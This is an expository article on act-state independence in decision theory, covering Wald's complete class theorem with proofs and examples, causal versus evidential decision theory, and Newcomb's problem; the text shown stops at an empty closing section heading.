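# Act-state independence and its failure for embedded and predicted agents

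## The statistician's decision problem and the complete class theorem

In decision theory, act-state independence is the assumption that the facts a decision-maker is unsure about do not depend on what the decision-maker chooses. A buyer deciding whether to accept a crate of bolts normally relies on this assumption, since the crate holds the same number of cracked bolts either way. The advice never to use a rule when another does at least as well whatever the facts are, and better for some of them, rests on the same assumption. So does the complete class theorem, a result from the 1940s by the mathematician Abraham Wald. Roughly, any rule that the advice does not exclude is also the best rule for someone who assigns some particular set of probabilities to the possible facts.

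Act-state independence can fail when the environment contains a predictor who has forecast the choice, an opponent who adapts to the decision-maker's habits, a population that reacts to an announced policy, or a copy of the decision-maker. Tracing the consequences requires some familiarity with the classical theory, because statisticians build the assumption into the setup of a decision problem and seldom state it as a separate premise.

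### The parts of the problem

Before Wald, statisticians had separate theories for testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, and nearly all of this work covered single-stage experiments. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated these as cases of one problem. He gives the example of a buyer who can accept or reject a lot of N manufactured units.

An unknown fraction p of the units are defective. Each possible value of p is a *state*, which describes everything that matters to the outcome except the buyer's choice. (Wald speaks of the unknown probability distribution of the data and writes Ω for the class of possible distributions. The two descriptions agree here because p determines the distribution.) Accepting and rejecting are the *acts*. Inspecting every unit would cost too much, so the buyer draws a sample, and the inspection results are the *observations*. A *decision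 rule*, or policy, is a function from possible observations to acts, or to probabilities of acts if the buyer is willing to leave some cases to a random draw.

A *loss* function assigns a number to each pair of state and act. Wald supposes that the buyer prefers to accept when p is below some threshold p₀. The loss from accepting is then zero up to the threshold and c₁(p − p₀) above it. The loss from rejecting is c₂(p₀ − p) below the threshold and zero above it. The *risk* of a rule in a state is the rule's expected loss when that state is actual, plus the expected cost of the inspections.

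Suppose a lot has 100 units, the threshold is 5 per cent, and the rule is to inspect two units and accept the lot only if both are sound. If 10 units are defective, the chance of drawing two sound ones is 90/100 × 89/99, or about 0.81. The risk in that state is 0.81 times the loss from accepting such a lot, plus the cost of two inspections. If only 2 units are defective, the rule wrongly rejects the lot with a probability of about 0.04, so the risk is 0.04 times the loss from rejecting a good lot, plus the same inspection cost. The rule has a risk for each state, and so far no single number measures how good it is overall.

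Economists and philosophers usually work with *payoffs* instead of losses. A payoff is a loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better, and the choice between them doesn't affect anything below.

### Comparing rules

One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no available rule dominates it. In an example from Wald, a statistician has nine observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and must decide whether its mean is below zero. The loss from a wrong answer is 1 if the mean is more than some small margin from zero, and 0 otherwise. One rule uses the average of the observations and another uses their median. The two have equal risk when the mean is inside the margin, and the average has lower risk everywhere outside it. The average therefore dominates, so a statistician who judges rules by their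 risk has no reason to use the median.

In most pairs of rules, each rule does better in some states, so choosing between them requires weighing the states against each other. A *prior* supplies the weights by assigning probabilities to the states. A rule is *Bayes-optimal* for a prior if no other rule has a higher expected payoff (a lower expected risk) under that prior, so several rules can be Bayes-optimal if they tie.

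The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* illustrate all these notions with a small example. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and the player must name the urn from the ball's colour. The loss is 10 for naming urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1, and 6 for the opposite mistake. A rule that does not randomise assigns one of two answers to each of the three colours, so there are eight such rules. The last column of the table follows from the notes' formula for expected risk.

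| The rule names urn 1 on seeing | Risk if it is urn 1 | Risk if it is urn 2 | Bayes-optimal when the prior probability of urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| no colour | 10 | 0 | up to 0.146 |
| green | 3 | 1.2 | 0.146 to 0.545 |
| blue | 8 | 2.4 | never |
| red | 9 | 2.4 | never |
| red or blue | 7 | 4.8 | never |
| red or green | 2 | 3.6 | never |
| blue or green | 1 | 3.6 | 0.545 to 0.706 |
| any colour | 0 | 6 | from 0.706 |

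The green rule dominates the blue rule, the red rule and the red-or-blue rule. The blue-or-green rule dominates the red-or-green rule because it has a lower risk for urn 1 and the same risk for urn 2. Each of the four remaining rules is optimal over some range of priors, while none of the dominated rules is optimal for any prior. The complete class theorem generalizes this pattern.

Admissibility alone is a weak recommendation for a rule. The rule that names urn 1 whatever the colour ignores the ball, yet it is admissible because no other rule has zero risk when the urn is urn 1. It does not dominate the inadmissible red-or-green rule, which does much better when the urn is urn 2. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, warns his students against assuming that any admissible rule improves on an inadmissible one. A statistician who learns that a rule is inadmissible knows that a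 better one exists, but may not know which.

Finally, Wald calls a class of rules *complete* if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. A statistician who considers only the rules in a complete class therefore loses nothing by it. The set of all rules is trivially complete, so the goal is to find small complete classes. Wald credits the statistician Erich Lehmann with the concept and the first result about it.

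### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that there are finitely many states, acts and possible observations, and that the decision-maker may randomise. Then two things hold.

(a) A rule that is Bayes-optimal for a prior giving every state positive probability is admissible.

(b) Every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

To prove part (a), suppose a rule is optimal for a prior that gives every state positive weight, but a second rule dominates it. The second rule's payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. Since that state has positive weight, the second rule has a higher expected payoff, which contradicts the optimality of the first. The proof works for any number of acts, and the lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003) give it for countably many states.

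Part (b) is the surprising half because it derives probabilities from the sole assumption that nothing dominates the rule. The proof is geometrical, and versions of it appear in Rougier's notes and in Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018). Demski values the theorem as an argument for Bayesian decision-making. Below, k is the number of states.

1. *Each rule is a point.* List the rule's expected payoffs in state 1, state 2 and so on up to state k. These k numbers are the coordinates of a point in k-dimensional space. Let S be the set of points that belong to available rules.

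2. *The set S is convex.* Take two rules and toss a coin that picks the first with probability t and the second with probability 1 − t. In every state the expected payoff of this procedure is t times the first rule's payoff plus 1 − t times the second's. As t runs from 0 to 1, the resulting points fill in the straight line between the two original ones. So S contains the whole line between any two of its points, which is what convexity means.

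3. *An admissible point has no available point above it.* Let r be the point of an admissible rule. Let Q be the set of all points, available or not, that are at least as high as r in every coordinate and higher in at least one. A rule with its point in Q would dominate the rule at r. There is no such rule, so S and Q have no point in common. Q is convex too.

4. *A hyperplane separates the two regions.* Two convex sets without a common point always have a hyperplane between them (a line if k is 2, a plane if k is 3). In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, w_k, not all zero, and a number c, such that w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k is at most c for every point x in S and at least c for every point x in Q. Since r belongs to S and points of Q lie as close to r as one likes, the sum at r is exactly c.

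5. *The normal vector is the prior.* No weight can be negative. If w₁ were, one could stay inside Q while raising the first coordinate without limit, and the sum would fall below c. So all the weights are zero or positive. Divide each by their total and they add up to 1, which makes them a prior. By step 4, no point of S has a higher weighted sum than r. That weighted sum is the expected payoff under the prior, so the rule at r is Bayes-optimal.

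In a finite problem, (b) implies that the Bayes-optimal rules form a complete class. Since S is closed and bounded, the points in S that are at least as good as a given inadmissible rule in every state include one with the largest sum of coordinates. No point in S dominates this one, and it dominates the original rule. Every inadmissible rule is therefore dominated by an admissible rule, which by (b) is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

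The proof does not assume that the decision-maker holds any beliefs about the states. The weights come out at the end and describe where the hyperplane lies. Wald stated explicitly that in many statistical problems one cannot postulate a prior, and that he discussed Bayes-optimal rules mainly because they help prove results about complete classes.

### Three acts and two states

*Complete Class* gives an example with two states and no observations. Each act can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the two states. Act A is (2, 2), act B is (1, 10) and act C is (10, 1).

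Neither B nor C dominates A, because each yields only 1 in one of the states. No prior favours A, even though it looks like a sensible, cautious choice on a list of single acts. If the first state has probability p, the expected payoff is 10 − 9p for B and 1 + 9p for C. The larger of these is at least 5.5 for every p, while A's expected payoff is always 2.

Randomising, which is step 2 of the proof, removes the apparent conflict. Choosing between B and C with a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 5.5 in each state, so this mixture dominates A. So does every mixture that gives C a probability between 1/9 and 8/9.

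The admissible rules are B, C and all mixtures of the two, which lie on the straight line from (1, 10) to (10, 1). That line is the separating hyperplane of step 4. Its two weights are equal, so for any mixture the proof gives a prior of one half on each state. Under this prior, B, C and all their mixtures tie at 5.5. A Bayesian with a fixed prior therefore never needs to randomise, since some unrandomised act always does as well. The theorem still requires mixtures, because without them A would be admissible and (b) would be false.

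The example also depends on what the payoffs measure. The coin averages 5.5 but yields either 1 or 10, and someone who dreads ending up with 1 may want to keep the certain 2. The usual reply is that the payoffs must already include such attitudes to risk, so that an even chance of 1 or 10 is worth 5.5 to this person. Demski justifies this assumption by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem separately within each state. The theorem derives payoffs of this kind from a person's preferences among gambles.

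### Priors that give a state no weight

Step 5 yields nonnegative weights, but part (a) requires all of them to be positive. This difference has led to mistakes in both directions.

Demski's post originally claimed that every admissible rule is optimal for some prior that gives each state positive probability. A commenter, jessicata, replied with a counterexample. A forecaster names a probability q, from 0 to 1, that a coin will land heads. The penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² after heads and q² after tails. Forecasting 0 is admissible, because any other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But a forecaster who gives heads a probability of h minimises the expected penalty by naming h, so 0 is optimal only for a prior that gives heads zero probability. In the picture, the available points form a curve that is level at the forecast of 0, so the only line that touches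 it there is parallel to an axis, and one of the two weights is zero. Demski conceded that the hyperplane theorem gives "at most" where he had assumed "less than". He suspected that his original claim might hold with finitely many acts, but did not know how to show it.

If the observations are also finite in number, the theorem holds in the stronger form that Rougier states: a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior with strictly positive values. He justifies the positive weights by arguing that the slightest improvement in any one coordinate would move an admissible point out of the set. This reason is incomplete, because it applies equally to the coin forecaster, for whom the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the flat faces and sharp corners that S has in a finite problem, where it is the set of mixtures of finitely many points. If a hyperplane touching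 S at an admissible corner runs parallel to an axis, it can be tilted until all its weights are positive without cutting into S. On a curved boundary, any such tilt may make the hyperplane cut into the set.

Economists use the same geometry with people in place of states and each person's utility as a coordinate. They call an undominated point a Pareto optimum. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that when people have piecewise-linear concave utilities over a set of options with flat faces, every Pareto optimum maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with all weights positive. A finite decision problem meets these conditions.

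Optimality for some prior doesn't guarantee admissibility, although the edited version of Demski's theorem reads as if it does. If we add a fourth act, D, with payoffs (10, 0), C dominates it. But C and D tie for best when the first state is certain, so D is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives the second state zero weight. The theorem therefore needs positive weights in (a) and must allow zero weights in (b), as stated above.

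Che and colleagues also showed that a point in a closed convex set is undominated if and only if it can be selected by a finite sequence of weighted maximisations. The first round maximises over the whole set, and each later round uses new weights to choose among the points that tied in the round before. Some weights may be zero in the earlier rounds, but all must be positive in the last. In the case of C and D, certainty of the first state leaves a tie, which any positive weight on the second state then breaks in favour of C. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell had earlier proved a similar result, that every undominated point is a limit of points that are optimal for positive weights. The converse fails with three or more coordinates, and Che and colleagues describe a tilted cone on which a sequence of such optimal points converges to a dominated one.

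### Infinite problems

Most real statistical problems have infinitely many states, since an unknown average can take any value on a continuous scale. The finite proof does not carry over directly, and there may even be no admissible rule. *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing any positive number a and losing 1/a, where a larger number always gives a smaller loss.

Wald proved a weaker form of the theorem under fairly general conditions. A rule is Bayes-optimal in the wide sense if, along some sequence of priors, the gap between its expected risk and the lowest attainable expected risk tends to zero. These rules form a complete class, at least among rules whose risk is bounded. One example is the sample average as an estimate of a normal mean under squared error. For a normal prior with a finite spread, the best estimate lies closer to the prior's centre than the sample average does,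 but its advantage over the sample average shrinks towards zero as the spread grows.

Wald proved the result by treating the problem as a game against Nature. He started with a rule that is not Bayes-optimal in the wide sense and scored every rule by how far its risk exceeds that rule's risk in each state. He then chose the rule whose worst excess is smallest. His theorems on games guarantee that such a rule exists and is Bayes-optimal in the wide sense. The original rule's excess is zero in every state, so the chosen rule's worst excess is at most zero, and its risk is never higher than the original's. Because only the chosen rule is Bayes-optimal in the wide sense, the two rules' risks must differ in at least one state. The chosen rule therefore dominates the original.

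Single priors are enough, without sequences, if the class of states is compact and the loss varies continuously with the state. Compact means roughly that no sequence of states runs off to infinity or towards a missing limit. The class of normal distributions with variance 1 and an unrestricted mean is not compact. Wald (1949), in a paper with the same title as the later book, *Statistical Decision Functions*, had removed the compactness condition of his earlier work from the main results for discrete observations. For continuous observations, he had replaced it with a milder condition that most textbook problems meet.

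A complete class in an infinite problem may still contain dominated rules. Charles Stein showed that when one estimates three or more normal means together, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors, another estimator dominates the sample averages. Rougier remarks that maximum likelihood, which recommends those averages, is still the most widely used method in applied work.

### What comes before the choice

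In Wald's general decision problem, the class Ω of possible distributions, the available decisions, the loss function and the cost of observation are given before the experimenter chooses a rule. Wald writes that Ω is "to be regarded as a datum of the decision problem", and the experimenter cannot choose which distribution in it is the true one.

*Complete Class* also includes observation errors in the states. When the temperature is zero, a thermometer reading of one degree and a correct reading belong to different states, so each state determines what the agent will observe. The agent knows how every act would turn out in each state and is uncertain only about which state is actual.

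Rougier, unusually, states the restriction explicitly. He assumes that the probabilities of the unknown quantities, given the observations, do not depend on the choice of action. He adds that decision theory can handle the more general case, but that this case is "seldom appropriate for Statistical Decision Theory".

The first step of the proof already uses the restriction. Two rules are points in the same space only because the same k states label the coordinates of both, and one rule can dominate another only if the two can be compared state by state. When a buyer inspects a lot of 100 units, the states are the possible numbers of defective units, from 0 to 100, and the buyer can list them before considering any sampling plan.

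## What it means for states to be independent of acts

A student has an exam tomorrow and is deciding whether to study tonight. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she will be happier not having studied, because she will have had a free evening. So she goes out.

This is a dominance argument, and it is plainly a bad one, since studying affects whether she passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a version of it, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supplies these payoffs and probabilities:

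| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 1 (probability 0.9) | −8 (probability 0.1) |
| She doesn't study | 5 (probability 0.2) | −2 (probability 0.8) |

Each payoff in the lower row is higher than the one above it. If the probability of passing were p whether or not she studied, the expected payoff would be 9p − 8 for studying and 7p − 2 for not studying. Not studying would be better by 6 − 2p, which is at least 4, so no value of p would favour studying. But her probability of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't, so the expected payoff is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

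The proof that a dominated rule is never optimal for a prior with positive weights multiplies both rules' payoffs by the same weights. It doesn't apply to the student, whose weights differ between acts. Dominance reasoning therefore also requires the states to be independent of the acts.

Dependence doesn't always change which act is better. With these payoffs, and a 0.2 chance of passing without study, studying is better only if it raises that chance above about 0.82. A student who could raise it only to 0.7 should still go out, but her dominance argument would be a bad reason for doing so.

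### Four conditions

*Logical independence* means that every act can be combined with every state. The exam table satisfies this condition, because a student can study and fail or skip studying and pass. Logical independence is therefore too weak to justify dominance reasoning.

Independence can also fail. In *Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey considers someone who could try to gain $1000 by work or by theft, and who cares which method they use. One way to record the difference is to split the state of success into "success by work" and "success by theft". Working can't be combined with "success by theft", so that cell of the table has no possible outcome.

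*Probabilistic independence* means that taking an act gives the agent no evidence about the state. That is, P(s | a) = P(s) for every state s and every available act a, where P(s | a) is the probability of s given that the agent takes a. These are the agent's own probabilities, so two people facing the same payoffs can disagree about whether the condition holds.

Jeffrey's example of nuclear deterrence, as presented in Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, shows that the better choice can depend on whether states are independent of acts. A nation that arms gets −100 in a war and 0 in peace. If it disarms, it gets −50 in a war and 50 in peace, which is 50 better than arming in either state. Someone who thinks war is equally likely whether or not the nation arms should therefore favour disarming. But a believer in deterrence might put the probability of war at 0.1 if the nation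 arms and 0.8 if it disarms. The expected payoffs are then −10 for arming and −30 for disarming, which favours arming.

In a statistical problem, states must be independent of acts once the observations are known. A buyer who accepts only crates with sound samples tends to accept good crates, so an outsider who hears that the buyer accepted a crate learns something about its contents. The buyer has already seen the sample and learns nothing more by accepting. Rougier's version of the assumption therefore uses probabilities given the observations.

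*Causal independence* means that the act does not influence which state is actual. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* gives a precise definition from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A state is causally independent of the choice between A and B if the claims "the state would obtain if the agent did A" and "the state would obtain if the agent did B" are either both true or both false.

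A state can be causally independent of an act without being probabilistically independent of it. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the idea that one gene inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer. The idea was wrong about smoking, but it separates the two conditions well. In Jeffrey's version, a smoker has a 0.3 chance of carrying the bad form of the gene. Carriers continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For non-carriers the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. Among people with the same form of the gene, smoking makes no difference to cancer. The probability of cancer given that the smoker continues is then

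(0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.093.

Given that the smoker quits, the same calculation yields 0.025. Quitting is good evidence of staying healthy, but it does nothing to prevent cancer.

An act can also determine a state without being evidence about it. Suppose that half of all students pass only if they study the night before, and the other half pass only if they rest. A student who doesn't know which kind she is has an even chance of passing whether she studies or rests, so her act is no evidence about the result, even though it determines the result. With the payoffs in the exam table, going out has the higher expected payoff. But a student of the first kind would get 1 by studying and −2 by going out, so she would do worse by going out. When states are probabilistically independent of acts, an act with the higher payoff in every state also has the higher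 expected payoff, but it can still turn out worse in a particular case.

The two conditions usually hold or fail together because, as Joyce (2009) explains, acts typically indicate outcomes only to the extent that they promote or prevent them. If a choice is treated as an intervention, meaning a change that comes from outside the system it acts on, a standard axiom of causal modelling implies that the choice is probabilistically independent of whatever it does not affect. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, objects that this doesn't follow for an agent who already has evidence about something causally downstream of the choice. Suppose that a lamp lights only if exactly one of two people flips a switch, and that one of them has learned from a reliable source that it will light. That person's own flip is now evidence that the other person won't flip, although neither influences the other.

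*Policy-level independence* means that the state does not vary with the agent's whole decision rule. It can fail even when no act affects the state. Suppose a supplier learns a buyer's inspection plan before packing a crate of 100 units. An accepted crate is worth 50 to the buyer if it has 2 defective units and 20 if it has 5, and a rejected crate is worth nothing. The buyer could plan to accept the crate without inspecting it, or to inspect two units, at a total cost of 1, and accept if both are sound.

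| | 2 defective | 5 defective |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without looking | 50 | 20 |
| Inspect two units | 47 | 17 |

Accepting the crate without inspecting it dominates inspecting it. But if the supplier packs 2 defective units for buyers who inspect and 5 for buyers who don't, a buyer who inspects gets 47 and one who doesn't gets 20. Nothing the buyer does after the crate is packed changes its contents, so the states are causally independent of the acts. They still depend on the buyer's plan, because the supplier packs fewer defective units for a buyer who is known to plan to inspect. If that buyer secretly skipped one inspection, they would get 50.

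If the state depends causally on the act, it also differs between policies that lead to different acts. Causal independence from policies is therefore a stronger requirement than causal independence from acts, and the student's exam fails both.

### Where Wald and Savage assume independence

Wald takes the policy-level condition for granted, because in his theory the experimenter chooses a whole decision function after the class of possible distributions is fixed. The risk r(F, δ) takes the distribution F and the decision function δ as separate arguments, and a test for dominance keeps F fixed while δ changes. In the supplier example, the test compares the two plans on the same crate, although the buyer would never receive the same crate under both.

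Wald's experimenters can choose which variables to observe, and can let early results guide later observations. But F is the joint distribution of all the variables, observed or not, and stays the same whichever ones they observe.

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, built the assumption into the definition of an act. His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. Each act yields one consequence if the egg is good and another if it is rotten. Savage therefore defines an act f as a function that assigns a consequence f(s) to every state s. A rational person, in his theory, ranks acts by

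U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states and u is the payoff of a consequence. There is one probability P(s) for each state, and it is the same for all acts. In a table with acts as rows, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, put it, Savage's probabilities attach to the columns. They have no way to vary from row to row.

Savage's definition of an act as a function on the states also makes logical independence automatic, since such a function has a value at every state. Probabilistic independence can't be stated in his framework. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* emphasises, "I choose act f" is not a proposition about Savage's states, so the agent assigns it no probability, and P(s | f) has no meaning. Savage also proposes treating the choice of a policy or plan as a single decision. If acts represent plans, the states must have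 the same probabilities whichever plan the person adopts.

Savage motivates his central axiom with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he buys. His reasoning has the same form as the student's, but it is better because his purchase won't sway the election. Savage's informal statement of this "sure-thing principle" doesn't mention independence, although Titelbaum reads him as requiring people to frame their decisions with independent acts and states.

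### Jeffrey's formula

Jeffrey's alternative, first published in 1965, treats acts and states alike as propositions with probabilities. An act's value is the payoff that the agent expects given that the act is taken:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(a, s),

where u(a, s) is the payoff of act a in state s. This is the calculation that gave 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. It requires no independence of any kind, provided that each possible combination of act and state settles everything the agent cares about and that the act has a positive probability.

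If the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, every P(s | a) equals P(s). Jeffrey's formula then becomes V(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s), which is Savage's formula with u(a, s) in place of u(f(s)). Dominance reasoning is therefore sound on Jeffrey's theory as well.

A little algebra shows what goes wrong otherwise. For any two acts a and b,

V(a) − V(b) = Σ P(s | a) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] + Σ [P(s | a) − P(s | b)] u(b, s).

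The first sum compares the payoffs state by state, and it can't be negative if a dominates b. The second sum measures the effect of moving from one set of probabilities to the other, and dominance doesn't restrict it. When a is not studying and b is studying, the first sum is 5.6 and the second is −6.3, for a total of −0.7, so the student should study. The second sum is zero if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts.

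We may not be able to tell from people's choices which formula they follow. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) considers agents whose probabilities for the states vary with their acts, as when a manager's effort affects a company's profits. If only the probabilities vary, the agent's preferences violate Savage's axioms. But effort is also unpleasant, so the payoffs may vary with the act too. Baccelli shows that the two kinds of variation can cancel out, so that the preferences satisfy all the axioms. Someone can therefore choose as Savage's theory requires without believing that the states are independent of the acts.

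### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers disagree about which kind of independence a table of states and acts needs. *Evidential decision theory* requires probabilistic independence. It judges an act by the expected value of the outcome given that the agent takes it, so Jeffrey's formula applies to any list of states. *Causal decision theory* requires causal independence and judges an act by what it would cause. In Joyce's formulation, an act's value is Σ P(K) u(a, K), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does. The probabilities of these hypotheses are the same for every act.

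Evidential and causal decision theory disagree in the case of Fisher's gene. Suppose that without cancer the payoff is 100 for continuing to smoke and 95 for quitting, and that with cancer the payoffs are 1 and 0. These numbers fit the differences that Jeffrey reports. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of cancer conditional on each act, 0.093 for continuing and 0.025 for quitting, which gives expected payoffs of 90.8 for continuing and 92.6 for quitting. Causal decision theory uses the overall probability of cancer, 0.067, for both acts, which gives 93.4 for continuing and 88.6 for quitting.

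Causal decision theorists object that the smoker who quits is giving up a pleasure to receive good news about a gene. *The counterexamples*, a chapter of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, states a dominance principle that fits this view. If one act is better than every other in each state on some list, and the agent believes the choice doesn't causally affect which state is true, the agent should take that act. Schmidtz and Wright add that conditional probabilities normally matter because they are a sign of influence. They think the correlation deserves weight if a smoker can't rule out that smoking causes cancer.

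Jeffrey questions whether this smoker has a decision to make. On his reading of Fisher's hypothesis, the gene has already fixed the smoker's probability of continuing at either 0.9 or 0.5, and deliberation can only reveal which. This reply requires both probabilities to stay fixed while the smoker deliberates. If the smoker thinks they describe other people and don't apply to this choice, quitting is no longer evidence about the gene, and the two theories agree.

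Evidential decision theory is also simpler than causal decision theory. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while philosophers still dispute what causation is. The best-known conflict between the two theories is Newcomb's problem, in which the state is a prediction of the agent's act.

Choosing between these theories doesn't settle whether to evaluate acts or policies. For example, a causal decision theorist should choose to inspect when picking an inspection plan that the supplier will see, but should skip the inspection when the crate is already packed and nobody will find out.

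### Payoff scales and incomplete lists

Act-state independence is easily confused with the assumption that payoffs have the same scale in every state. Savage discusses someone who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. The bathing suit is the better purchase only if the picnic is near water, so its value seems to vary with the state. Savage answers that the final consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, not owning the suit, and he assumes that the person's preferences among these consequences are the same in every state.

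Even this leaves the scale undetermined. Baccelli sets out a well-known argument that one can multiply all the payoffs in a state by a positive number, adjust the probabilities to compensate, and leave every preference unchanged. The adjusted probabilities still don't vary with the act. In the earlier example of three acts and two states, B had payoffs (1, 10) and C had (10, 1), and they tied when each state had probability 1/2. If we double the payoffs in the first state, they become (2, 10) and (20, 1), and the acts tie when the first state has probability 1/3. The choice of scale therefore affects which prior we attribute to the agent, but not which acts dominate others, because doubling both payoffs in a state never changes which is higher.

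Independence is also separate from the assumption that the true state is on the agent's list. A buyer may list every possible number of cracked bolts in a crate that actually contains washers. The contents don't depend on what the buyer does, but the list omits them. The student's list of passing and failing covers every possibility, but which one comes true depends on whether she studies.

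## Dominance when the state is a prediction of the act

In Newcomb's problem, a person chooses between two acts, and the state of the world is a prediction of that choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Most philosophers then knew decision theory in Jeffrey's version. According to *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of Eells's book, Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's formula and dominance.

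A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A person can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The person knows all this and cares only about the money.

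| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column by Martin Gardner, Nozick went through the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers who had tried to solve the problem. Eighty-nine said they would take one box and 37 said they would take both. Most of the others thought the conditions were impossible or contradictory.

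### The argument for taking both boxes

The argument has three premises.

1. The opaque box is already either full or empty, and the choice can't change which.
2. Whether it is full or empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.
3. If one act pays more than another in every state, it is the better choice.

The claim that the choice can't change the contents is a claim of causal independence, and it is true as long as nothing influences the past. In a letter, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar doubted that the box has to be definitely full or definitely empty before anyone opens it, and compared the box to an electron passing through two slits. Nozick replied by imagining that the opaque box has a transparent back and that someone has been looking into it for a week. The contents are then plainly settled, and he didn't think this changed the decision problem.

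Comparing the payoffs requires only that the act and the state be logically independent, which they are if the predictor can make a mistake. An infallible predictor would rule out two cells of the table, including the one that pays $1,001,000.

The claim that an act is better if it has a better outcome in every state is false without restriction, because it also implies that the student should not study. Most two-boxers therefore apply it only to states that are causally independent of the acts. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, call the restricted principle causal dominance, and they require the agent to know that the choice has no influence on the states. The restricted principle still implies that the agent should take both boxes. But someone who thinks that dominance requires probabilistic independence can reject this argument, because deciding to take both boxes is strong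 evidence that the opaque one is empty.

Policy-level independence fails too, since the predictor fills the box for people who are disposed to one-box and leaves it empty for the rest. Several letter writers said their choice would depend on when the predictor made the forecast. If it came after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try to settle on one-boxing so that the predictor could detect it. If it came before, they would take both boxes. This is sound causal reasoning, just as it is sound for a buyer to adopt an inspection plan while the supplier is still packing the crate. Some also hoped to change their minds at the last minute, but Nozick thought they underestimated the predictor.

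### The accuracy threshold

Let a be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever act the person chooses. The evidential expected payoffs are

V(one box) = 1,000,000a

V(both boxes) = 1,000a + 1,001,000(1 − a) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a.

One-boxing has the higher value when the predictor's accuracy, a, is above 0.5005, because 2,000,000a is then greater than 1,001,000. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

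The expected advantage of two-boxing, in dollars, is 1,000 − 1,000,000(2a − 1), where a is the predictor's accuracy. The first term is the $1,000 that two-boxing adds in either state. The second reflects how much less likely the opaque box is to be full if the person takes both. When a is 0.99, the total is −$979,000. If the predictor is better at recognising one kind of person than the other, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

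The threshold is so low only because the possible prize is a thousand times the sure one. If the opaque box could hold just $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. The calculation also treats each dollar as equally valuable. The political scientist William Riker suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree only because they value money differently, but Nozick answered that people who disagree about the boxes may make all the same choices among ordinary gambles.

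Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing however accurate the predictor is. If q is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000.

### Influence and evidence

Nozick first considered limiting dominance to states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, but rejected this because of a case much like Fisher's gene. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in a person's thirties, and people who inherit the gene also inherit a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The son would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a professional baseball player, whether or not he has the gene. Nozick writes that it would be "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because that would make it likely that the healthy man was his father. His choice of career can't affect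 who his father is. Nozick concluded that dependence counts against dominance only if the act influences the state, not if it merely changes our estimate of the state.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives a related argument for two-boxing. If the person could see into the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. She already knows she would do this with better information, so it seems strange to do anything else just because she can't look.

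One-boxers can point out that a gene does not track anyone's reasoning about careers, whereas the predictor's record covers people who have thought about these very boxes. Many letter writers made a version of this point, saying that if the dominance argument convinced someone, the predictor would have foreseen it. Nozick thought they had misread the two-boxer, who expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks it right to take both boxes. But he also warned against settling a hard case by comparing it with an easy one, since whatever makes the case hard may also change the answer. He applied the same warning to one-boxers who called the problem equivalent to one in which the person chooses first, in plain view.

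### Why one-boxers end up richer

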